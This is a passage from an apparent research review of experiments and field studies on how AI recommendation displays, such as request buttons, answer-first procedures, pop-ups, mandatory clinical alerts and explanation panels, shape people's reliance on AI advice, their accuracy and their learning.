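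A shorter wait can also lead people to consult recommendations more often without increasing their reliance on them to the same extent. In a related dot experiment in *Is it auto or manual?*, the recommendation loaded automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, people more often looked at the recommendation and then disagreed with it.

### When almost everyone asks

People sometimes ask for recommendations more often than this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that one language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time, so that relying on it would produce errors.

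In the first experiment, 36 percent of responses from people without AI were "I don't know" or an equivalent, such as a blank, compared with 6 percent from people who could press a button to ask the model. In a repeat with prerecorded answers, which ruled out technical failures, the figures were 44 and 3 percent, respectively. In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

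Two of these experiments differed only in whether the model's answer appeared on request or automatically beside every question.

| | On request: without AI | On request: with AI | Automatic: without AI | Automatic: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 35% | 1% |
| "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 27% | 7% |
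| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 27% | 14% |

Making people ask for recommendations offered little protection against misleading ones, because people usually asked. They requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when it was. People are least likely to leave a recommendation hidden when they have no answer of their own, and in this experiment people without AI knew little more than a quarter of the answers. Participants in the face-matching experiment, who could judge most pairs well on their own, asked for recommendations on only about a quarter of them.

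Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty before they commit to an answer when the AI has offered a fluent one. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when advice was available and no money was at stake. A simpler explanation is that participants did not know the model was nearly always wrong. With equal gains and losses, answering gains more than it loses on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, so anyone who believed the AI was usually right had good reason to answer. On this reading, people misjudged the model's accuracy on this kind of question, and the advice did not otherwise make them less willing to admit ignorance.

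People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" answers. The experiments cannot show what would happen with a model that is usually right, where fewer "I don't know" answers could mean more correct ones.

### A second button before the answer

If people ask for recommendations too readily, a display can make asking harder. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 100 people answered multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could click a button to see a language model's choice. For 53 of them, clicking it brought up a second button on topics where they had outscored the model in a short quiz. They then had to confirm that they wanted to see the prediction,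 and were shown estimates of how many questions out of ten they and the model would each get right.

People in this group looked at the model's answers significantly less often. Their accuracy did not change significantly in foreign policy (from 40 to 46 percent) or mathematics (from 67 to 66 percent), two topics on which the model was right only about 30 percent of the time. They took four to five seconds longer per question on these topics, though the study found no general effect on time.

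People in the friction group also asked for the model's answer less often in biology, where the second button never appeared because no one beat the model. The model was right about 90 percent of the time there, while participants got 67 percent right with or without the friction. The friction group may have concluded from the warnings on other topics that the model was weak in general. Friction meant to discourage use of a model on topics where it does poorly can therefore also deter people from using it on topics where it is accurate.

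Collins and colleagues interpret the fall in clicks as a fall in overreliance, but clicks measure only how often people looked at the recommendation. The researchers did not record what people would have answered before looking, and some participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. It is also unclear whether it was the extra click or the message that deterred people. One participant cited the accuracy figures as a major reason for not looking, and a display could show those figures without the second button.

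### Showing the verdict only after a disagreement

A two-step procedure lets people think first and doesn't rely on them to request the recommendation. In their third face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues used a version that showed the system's verdict only if it contradicted the person's first answer, and the person could then keep or change that answer. Each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs this way, 40 with the verdict shown at once and 40 without AI.

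People were significantly more accurate with either display than without AI. They got 93.2 percent right when the verdict appeared only after a disagreement and, judging by the reported errors, about 92.3 percent with the concurrent display. This difference was not significant. The system alone was right on 92.5 percent of pairs.

The totals were again similar, but the errors differed. People did better if they answered first than with the concurrent display when the system was right, but worse when it was wrong. When the system was right, their first answer disagreed with it on 11 percent of pairs, and they switched to the right answer in 59 percent of those disagreements. The worse result when the system was wrong is surprising, because people usually kept a right first answer. They disagreed with the system on 74 percent of these pairs and kept their answer in 84 percent of those disagreements.

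The problem arose in the other 26 percent, where the person had made the same mistake as the system, so no verdict appeared to prompt a second look. Final answers agreed with the system on 38 percent of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 28 percent for the concurrent display. Whether overreliance fell or rose therefore depends on whether these shared mistakes count. People accepted a wrong verdict they had seen in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.1 percent for the concurrent display. Adding the shared mistakes raises the 0.9 percent to 2.8 percent. All these figures are uncertain because there were only three wrong predictions per person and display.

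Answering first also made people reluctant to accept good advice. They kept a wrong first answer in 41 percent of the cases where the system correctly contradicted them. When they switched to the right answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake, but they were more confident when they rejected a wrong verdict from the system.

### Three ways to slow acceptance

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing functions with displays that showed the recommendation at once. Online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing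 another.

In the first forcing design, participants clicked a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they gave their own answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change it. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom worked with two displays.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 percent of the time and picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed it 48 percent of the time and picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People without AI picked the right ingredient in 49 percent of the same cases, so wrong suggestions did considerable harm even when the display slowed people down.

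Across all cases, people picked the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57 percent) as with the immediate displays (56 percent), compared with 42 percent without AI. Since the forcing designs raised accuracy when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered it when the AI was right. With three right suggestions for every wrong one, the averages imply that accuracy with right suggestions was about 72 percent with the immediate displays and about 67 percent with the forcing designs.

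The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them. As Kokje and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to tell whether on-demand display reduces overreliance by itself. Their experiment found no significant reduction.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate displays (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower on average with the forcing designs, but not significantly. The researchers nevertheless describe a trade-off between a design's popularity and its effect on overreliance, partly because people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. That correlation may reflect differences between people as much as differences between designs.

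Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on *need for cognition*, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait gave the best complete answer, with the right ingredient and the right replacement, 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without. For people low in it, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, and the difference was not significant.

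### When a first answer increases overreliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested the two-step procedure on its own and got the opposite result. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and the others saw it only after giving their own answer. In each group, about half also saw an explanation. The simulated AI was wrong about four of the students, and participants received no feedback between cases.

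People who answered first were significantly more likely to follow the wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times those of people who saw the prediction at once. Explanations did not significantly change this. People who answered first switched to the AI's answer in 35 percent of disagreements. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view afterwards. The experiment did not test this suggestion, which conflicts with the idea that people stick to their first answer.

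The results may differ from those of the meal experiment because the AI made a different kind of error. In the meal experiment, someone who had already identified the rice as the main source of carbohydrates could notice that it was missing from the AI's list. In the student task, the researchers chose the wrong predictions at random, and the explanation always listed the three facts that best supported the prediction, so even people who had already thought about the case had little to help them spot the mistake. They also had reason to doubt themselves, since first answers were right 67 percent of the time.

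The result needs confirmation with other cases, since all participants saw the same four errors and no one earned a bonus for accuracy. Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the earlier experiment with veterinary radiologists, those who answered first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its output at once. A two-step procedure may therefore not reduce overreliance in every task.

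The two-step procedure reliably takes longer. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the two-step group took 16.4 minutes on average and the other group took 13.8. A fixed wait adds even more time. At 30 seconds per case, it adds 50 minutes to every 100 decisions, including those where the person would have been right to accept the recommendation immediately.

Users' trust in the AI did not vary in the same way as their reliance on it. With explanations, people reported more trust if they answered first (3.34 compared with 3.09 on a five-point scale). Without explanations, they reported slightly less (3.20 compared with 3.25). The effect of explanations on trust that an experiment finds can therefore depend on whether people answer first.

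### Thinking first and learning

If answering first made people study the AI's reasons more closely, they should also learn more from them. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports earlier experiments on nutrition that tested this. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a given nutrient. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

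The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who rises from 50 to 75 percent correct gains half of the available 50 points and scores 0.5. If performance fell, they divided the loss by the starting score.

In the first experiment, with 251 people, the AI's recommendation and explanation appeared together with the question. In the second, with 268 people, they appeared after participants had given a first answer. In the third, with 221 people, only the explanation appeared, and participants had to work out the answer from it. Each experiment also included questions without AI, after which participants learned only whether they had been right.

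| Form of help | Improvement while helped | Same measure without AI | Learning afterwards | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after a first answer | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved the decisions people made with them, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than working without AI. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants confirmed this. Answering first did not help people learn, even though the same explanation was on the screen. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the explanation with what they knew. If so, a two-step procedure may reduce overreliance in some tasks because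 people reflect more on their own knowledge, even though they still pay little attention to the AI's explanation.

Without a recommendation, people had to use the explanation because it was their only help. But the experiments do not show whether people would notice a faulty explanation or reason from it to a wrong answer, because the AI was always right. The benefit was uneven, as with the forcing designs. People high in need for cognition learned more from the explanations alone than people low in it, with scores of 0.39 and 0.26.

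## Pop-up windows: who opens them, for how long and with what result

A recommendation often comes with more detail than fits beside it, such as the reasons for it or the evidence against it. Designers can put this detail in a pop-up window that covers part of the screen until the user closes it. Some windows open only when the user clicks a button. Others open automatically, and a few of these also make the user confirm before closing them or acknowledge them before continuing. A window that opens automatically reaches people who would never have clicked, but it also takes up the time of people who don't need it.

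### Windows that students open

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2021), Conati, Barral and colleagues recorded students' clicks and gaze in an experiment with a tutoring system. The system teaches university students an algorithm for finding values of several variables that do not conflict. It tracks how students use its tools and shows a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less, when their behaviour resembles that of earlier students who learned little. Under each hint, some students had a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?", which opened a six-page window explaining how the system had classified them and chosen the hint. Because the hints are recommendations about how to study, the experiment measured learning instead of the accuracy of individual decisions.

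The analysis covered 30 students who had the button and 17 who did not, all of whom had received at least one hint. Of the 30, 24 opened the window at least once, and all of them had done so by their second hint. On average, these 24 opened it for 75 percent of their hints and looked at the explanations for 38.5 seconds per hint. The standard deviation was 39.2 seconds and individual figures ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical student did. If the six students who never opened the window are counted as zeros, the averages fall to about 31 seconds per hint and 60 percent of hints.

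Students with a higher need for cognition looked at the explanations for longer, and this trait accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in viewing time. The six who never clicked said that the hint was clear enough or that they had not wanted it. The first two pages received about two-thirds of all page views, and nobody reached the page explaining how the system ranked its hints, which was at the end of the longest path.

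The explanations did not significantly improve learning. Between a test before the session and one after it, students who opened them gained 49 percent of the marks they had left to gain, compared with 45 percent for students without the button. They also trusted the hints more and found them more helpful. However, Conati and colleagues left the six students who never clicked out of this comparison and kept everyone in the control group, including any who would not have clicked either. The students who remained may have been more interested in the hints to begin with.

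Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, while conscientious students tended to learn less. This could be a chance finding, because the researchers tested eleven traits one at a time without correcting for the number of traits. Eleven independent tests have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

### Opening the window automatically

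The same research group then tried to reach students who seemed likely to benefit from explanations but unlikely to open them. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), Bahel, Sriram and Conati recruited 39 students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The window opened only on a click for 16 students, while for the other 23 its first page opened automatically beside every hint. If students in the stronger-prompt group closed it within 27 seconds, they saw a box with reasons to read the explanations and a prompt to confirm that they wanted to close them. The researchers chose 27 seconds because it was the median time students high in need for cognition had spent in the window in the earlier experiment.

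The researchers had also piloted a stricter design, in which students briefly could not close the hint and could only open the explanation. Pilot participants preferred the automatic window, so the researchers dropped the lock, and its effect on learning remains unknown. But the automatic window was so prominent in the pilot that people looked at the explanation before the hint and got confused. The researchers then made the hint's text larger and added a sentence explaining what the second window was for.

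| | Window opened by the student | Window opened automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received hints | 16 | 20 |
| Saw the first page | 7 (44%) | 20 (100%) |
| Went on to further pages | 3 (19%) | 14 (70%) |
| Average viewing time per hint, without outliers | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Share of possible learning gained | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Access clearly rose, but the difference in average viewing time depends on which students are included. The researchers removed two outliers from the control group. These must have been the two students who looked at the later pages for 171 and 227 seconds per hint, because the remaining 14 could not have averaged 6.6 seconds if either had been among them. With both included, the control average would be about 31 seconds. The researchers also removed an outlier from the other group, so its average might rise too. The typical student still looked at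 the explanations for much longer when the window opened automatically, because nine of the 16 control students never opened it.

Students spent less time looking at the first page as it reappeared. On its first appearance, all but one looked at it for at least five seconds, and some for about 40. By the fourth to sixth appearance, they looked at it for between 0.8 and 5 seconds.

The confirmation box seems to have had little effect. Ten students saw it, and seven closed the window anyway. Four of those seven had earlier spent more than 27 seconds in the window, so the box prompted them to stay with material they partly knew. The three students who stayed did so for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds and opened between one and five more pages. Most of the increase in use therefore probably came from opening the window automatically.

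The difference in learning was 2.9 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for a change in how a window opens. Students in the earlier experiment gained 0.45 without any explanations, so part of the difference comes from the control group learning unusually little, perhaps because of how the researchers selected it. Bahel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.5 between viewing time and learning across all students. But the two groups differed in both, so pooling them would produce a correlation even if viewing time made no difference within either group. The two control students who read the most learned very little. The experiment is good evidence that students consult explanations more when the window opens automatically, but the effect on learning needs confirmation in a larger sample.

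Students rated the automatic explanations as somewhat more confusing and distracting, but the difference was not significant. The window covered part of the problem they were solving, and two students complained that it appeared too often. The researchers suggest returning to a button once a student's attention to the first page starts to fall. A more noticeable button might also help, because three of the nine control students who never opened the window had not noticed that they could.

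### Evidence for and against behind two buttons

Both tutoring experiments used explanations of hints that the system had already given. A detail window can also replace the recommendation. In Miller's 2023 "Evaluative AI" framework, the system offers evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, and the user decides what to look at. This is meant to get people to form and test their own hypotheses instead of reacting to the system's answer.

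*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this with 375 people in Germany. For each of four real people, participants used 20 characteristics, such as age, education and part-time work, to estimate the probability that the person's net income was above the national median. The AI was a simple statistical model that would have been right in 15 of the 20 cases in the pool. It sorted SHAP values into arguments for and against a high income and displayed them as charts and text. One group had to click separate buttons to see the two sides, while another saw the same evidence on the screen from the start. Few experiments come this close to directly comparing an on-demand display with a fixed panel.

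Kornowicz measured decision quality with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the true answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores earned participants a larger bonus. A participant who estimates an 80 percent chance that a person earns more than the median scores 0.04 if the person does and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25, and the AI's estimates scored 0.178.

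| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision | Mentioned the AI when describing their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | not applicable |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 | 38% |
| Evidence always visible | 0.185 | 56 | 50% |
| Recommendation and evidence always visible | 0.201 | 57 | 53% |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 | 51% |

Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 (63 percent) opened the evidence in every round. They usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, which suggests that they treated the buttons as one command to show everything. If they had been testing a hypothesis, they might have studied one side before deciding whether they needed the other.

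The Brier scores did not differ significantly across the five groups. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the gap between visible evidence and evidence behind buttons is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be suggestive if it were the only comparison, but it is one of ten possible pairs. Unopened evidence cannot explain the gap. People who skip the evidence should do about as well as people without AI, so a group in which only some people read it should score between 0.185 and 0.200. The group with buttons scored 0.230, so either the buttons themselves made people's estimates worse or, more plausibly, chance played a large part.

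Kornowicz did not measure how far people's estimates moved towards the AI's, so the experiment does not show how much they relied on it. The nearest substitute is how often they mentioned the AI afterwards, which did not differ significantly between the groups with AI. When explaining their decisions, people without AI named an average of 3.1 characteristics, while the groups with AI named between 1.6 and 2.0. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the system, even when it offered only evidence, but they could also have named fewer characteristics because they had something else to write about.

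In a similar experiment on house prices, which Kornowicz discusses, people did make better decisions when they saw evidence for several options and no recommendation. That experiment showed some of the evidence by default and used six features, compared with 20 in Kornowicz, so participants had less to open and read.

Some interfaces let users do more than open and close a window. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) describes an interactive console that let people change the facts of a case and see how the prediction would change. Participants used either the console or a fixed explanation to predict whether defendants in two sets of court data would reoffend, and to guess people's professions from short biographies.

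People found the interactive version more useful in the two court tasks, but it did not improve their decisions in any of the three tasks. In the court tasks, people who used it were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to identify the features that most influenced the model's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the interactive version to explore their existing beliefs and so reinforced them.

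The same experiments varied how closely the cases resembled the model's training data, for example by training it on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. In the court tasks, people followed wrong predictions less often on cases unlike the training data, and occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone. With the biographies, which are easier for people to judge, they agreed with the AI more on the unfamiliar cases. Whether people can catch a model's errors thus depends on the task as well as on what the display lets them explore.

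### Why people leave explanations unopened

The share of people who open an explanation ranges from 24 of 30 students in the first tutoring experiment to seven of 16 in the follow-up. It may depend on how many opportunities they have to open one. Students in the first tutoring experiment received an average of 2.6 hints, and Kornowicz's participants made four decisions. Participants in the face-matching experiments judged dozens of pairs and asked for the system's verdict on about a quarter of them.

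People also skip explanations when they have only one decision to make. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from the Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which 363 business students set a price for a holiday rental, received a recommended price from a human or an AI advisor, and could ask for an explanation before choosing a final price. Only half of the students asked for one, and they were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many who asked kept their original price, although every recommendation would have increased their expected revenue. Students were particularly reluctant to lower a price. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, which an explanation of market factors does little to address.

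*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people sometimes avoid explanations on purpose. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people acted as loan officers and reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers. An AI system rated one borrower in each pair low risk and the other high risk. Participants could choose to see an explanation, which might reveal that the system penalised women or borrowers who were not white. About 80 percent looked at the predictions and about 45 percent at the explanations (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*).

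People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender. Chan calls this wilful ignorance, because people who saw that the system penalised a group were more likely to override it and risk their bonus. A larger or brighter button would do little to get people to open an explanation they prefer to avoid.

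In a separate experiment, Chan removed the conflict between money and fairness and asked what people would pay for an explanation. The AI had labelled a loan applicant with a two-year gap in employment as high risk. Participants could bid for one line naming the main feature behind the label. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent the two years on a training course. This information made the explanation more valuable, because the AI had been trained on data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job.

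An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the gap was the main reason for the label in 50 of 100 such cases. A participant who knows nothing about the course will predict default in all 100, whatever reason the explanation gives, so the explanation does not help them. Now suppose the participant knows that all 100 applicants were on a course, that 40 of the 50 labelled because of the gap repay, and that 45 of the other 50 default. Without the explanations, predicting default every time is right in 10 + 45 = 55 cases. With them, the participant can predict repayment when the gap was the main reason and default otherwise, which is right in 40 + 45 = 85 cases.

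Contrary to this reasoning, participants' bids fell by 25.6 percent after they learned about the course. Bids rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers first walked participants through the reasoning. Chan concludes that people do not anticipate how an explanation would combine with what they already know. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a loan officer who has met the applicant may skip the explanation in the cases where it would help most.

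Bids may also have fallen because of the order in which they were made. According to the preregistration, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), participants always bid first without the extra information and then with it, so their curiosity may have faded by the second bid. The comparison with people who received guidance avoids this problem, because they bid in the same order. But the guidance also drew their attention to the explanation, which could have raised their bids by itself. As a further check, the plan was to show half the participants the explanation only after their prediction was final, so that their bids would reflect curiosity alone.

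### Unprompted pop-ups and the off switch

If people undervalue help, a system can offer it unasked, but users may then switch the system off. To study when they do so, Mayer and Steyvers, in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, built a deliberately annoying assistant. Their 198 participants watched a moving grid and judged which column was producing the most black squares. The correct column's production rate differed from the others' by 30 percent in the easiest trials and 1 percent in the hardest. Each participant did ten trials at each of four difficulty levels.

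Some participants had no AI, and others could request help from a system that was right 80 percent of the time. For the rest, an offer of help popped up on every trial, on a random half of the trials or on the hardest half. The pop-up blocked the answer buttons for six seconds. Advice took 12 seconds in total to arrive, whether people requested it or accepted an offer.

People followed the advice too often on easy trials, where many could have done without it, and not often enough on hard ones. The students who judged drifting dots in the experiments by Liang and colleagues similarly asked for too little help with hard images. Participants with AI also gave fewer correct answers per minute than those without it, although they could have done better than the control group by using the AI only where it was worth the wait. Suppose someone takes 12 seconds per trial and is right half the time,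 which gives 2.5 correct answers a minute. If advice raises accuracy to 80 percent but adds 12 seconds, the rate falls to 2.0. If the advice added only three seconds, the rate would rise to 3.2.

The more often pop-ups had appeared recently, the more likely people were to switch the AI off. Whether they switched it back on depended on how hard the trials were. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, reports that people were slow to turn it back on even when the advice would clearly have helped. An unnecessary pop-up on an easy case therefore not only takes seconds to dismiss but may also lead the user to switch the AI off and miss its help on a hard case later.

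A system could weigh the benefit of each pop-up against the risk of losing the user. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) describes a model that uses a user's behaviour to estimate how engaged they are, and withholds help that might make them disengage or switch the help off. In simulations, the model did better than always helping or never helping. The simulated users behave as the researchers assume people do, so the approach still needs testing with real users.

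Unprompted help may also mislead more people when it is wrong. Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, found that people who received help only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to be misled than people who received it unasked. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, having to ask protected few people, because nearly everyone requested the misleading answers. A request button can protect only people who don't use it or who think harder about an answer because they asked for it.

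*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) tested 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States on four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each participant was randomly assigned to no AI, advice they had to click to see, advice shown by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. The researchers concluded that AI can reduce such biases, but that its effect depends on both the design of the AI and the bias.

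### Field evidence: panels that counsellors open

Most laboratory participants use a display for an hour or less and have no work of their own to do. Deployments show what professionals open over several weeks, although they rarely isolate the effect of the display. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) logged how counsellors in Germany used an AI assistant for email counselling, with trained students playing the clients. The emails appeared on the left of the screen, with panels on the right that counsellors could expand one at a time. Some panels summarised the client's messages, while others suggested methods for the next reply or hypotheses about the client's relationships.

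Over four weeks, 31 counsellors opened panels 1,128 times, a total that includes two ordinary tools for notes and annotations. They opened the suggested methods most often (190 times), then the hypotheses (178 times). In an average email thread, each of these two panels was open more than 20 percent of the time. Counsellors had at least one panel open in 53 percent of the sessions in which they were typing a reply. The hypotheses or suggested methods were open in 26 percent of sessions and the summaries in 18 percent.

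These figures probably overstate how much the counsellors read. The researchers acknowledge that counsellors may have used the notes panel last and simply left it open. Counsellors also tended to open the panels in the order they appeared on the screen, so some openings reflect a panel's position more than the counsellor's interest. The researchers had also asked the counsellors to explore the tools and comment on them.

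Counsellors used the hypotheses frequently but made seven negative comments about them and three positive ones, partly because they found the hypotheses superficial. Steigerwald and colleagues suggest that even suggestions people disagree with can stimulate reflection. Counsellors opened the diagram of the client's social network less and less as cases went on, and 14 of the 15 comments on it were negative, many of them about wrong roles and duplicated institutions. The trial did not measure whether the panels improved the counselling.

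### Field evidence: alerts that clinicians must acknowledge

A study at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi tested pop-up windows that clinicians could not ignore (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). It evaluated AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a patient's record for errors while the clinician fills it in. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, carried out the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model and funded the work.

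In an earlier version of the system, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The new version checks every record automatically, and the severity of any problem determines whether the clinician has to look at the feedback. A green tick means that the system found no concerns. A yellow bell signals moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but they need not change their decision.

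Penda adjusted this scheme after watching people use it. When there was no green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Early versions raised red alerts for minor gaps in the patient's history, so Penda set a higher threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring red alerts. At one point, acknowledging one red alert set off another check of an unfinished record, which could produce a string of irrelevant pop-ups.

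The study covered 39,849 visits. About half the clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, received AI Consult. For the rest, the system ran invisibly so that the researchers could count the alerts these clinicians would have seen. The researchers tracked the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. At the start, this share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, even though clinicians with AI Consult had to acknowledge every red alert. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

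Forcing clinicians to view the alerts therefore did not at first lead them to act on the alerts. One reason may be that responses were slow in the first weeks, so some alerts arrived after the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient.

Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, after the coaching had begun, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with AI Consult and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent and 57 percent. In the first month, the reductions were 6 percent for diagnosis and 4 percent for treatment, and neither was statistically significant.

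The reductions were larger in visits with a red alert for the category concerned, at 32 percent for diagnosis and 18 percent for treatment. This fits the idea that the mandatory pop-ups caused much of the improvement, but the visits with red alerts may have differed between the groups. Over the study, the share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent among the others. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some of the problems that trigger alerts. No group received the same advice in an optional panel, so the study cannot separate the effect of the pop-ups from those of the advice and the coaching.

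The physicians judged only the written record, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not significant.

The colours were only a rough guide to the quality of treatment. The physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54 percent where it was yellow and 34 percent where it was green. These percentages are uncertain because pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Even so, a clinician who took the green tick as proof of a sound treatment plan would often have been wrong.

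## Text, highlights and charts beside the recommendation

Many users never click to open an explanation. A panel that is always on the screen removes that step, but users can still ignore it. Designers also have to choose its form, such as highlights on the case, a bar chart or several paragraphs of text. Some forms take longer to read, and some may be more convincing whether or not the recommendation is right.

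The type of explanation seems to make little difference to task performance on average. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between types. But patterns of use can differ even when average performance is the same, so it still matters what people do with the extra seconds that a longer explanation takes.

### The same reasons in three forms

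*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared three forms of explanation. As in their experiment on the two-step procedure, participants predicted which students would drop out, and the AI was right for 11 of the 15 students. The 283 people in the analysis all answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction. A table showed the facts about each student, such as grades and unpaid fees.

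For 74 participants, the table showed the facts that counted towards the prediction in green or red, with stronger colours for more important facts. Another 63 saw the contributions as a bar chart, and 74 read a text that ChatGPT had written from feature-importance values. The remaining 72 saw no explanation. The text included more than those values, although the researchers describe the content of the three forms as the same. One sample, about 270 words long, includes the guess that a fairly stable economy may have helped the student find part-time work.

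The table shows how long people took to give their final answer, compared with people who saw no explanation. It also shows how the odds of switching to the AI's prediction changed when that prediction contradicted their first answer.

| Form of explanation | Time on final answer | Odds of switching (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
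| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

Across all groups, people took a median of 5.9 seconds to give their final answer. This figure and the ratios in the table suggest very rough medians of 3 seconds without an explanation, 5 with highlights, 9 with a chart and 11 with text. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person could read 44 words in 11 seconds, about a sixth of the sample text. People who had the text therefore probably left most of it unread, even though they spent the longest on the AI's output.

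Much of the difference in viewing time comes from the forms themselves. Participants had just studied the table in which the highlights appeared, but they had to search the chart for the facts that interested them, and a long text takes time even to skim. A longer viewing time therefore doesn't show that people found a form more useful or thought harder about it.

The comparison has another weakness, because the study ran in two rounds with different AI systems. In the first round, which compared highlights with no explanation, the researchers chose the predictions themselves and worked out explanations to fit. In the second, which compared the chart with the text, a real model made the predictions, and the researchers had limited its training so that it would err as often as the first system. The gap between highlights and text may therefore partly reflect the change of system. The comparisons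 within each round are more reliable.

For every form, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. They also took longer over the final answer if they had taken longer over the first, perhaps because they were less sure about those students. Neither experience with AI nor knowledge of the subject predicted how long they took.

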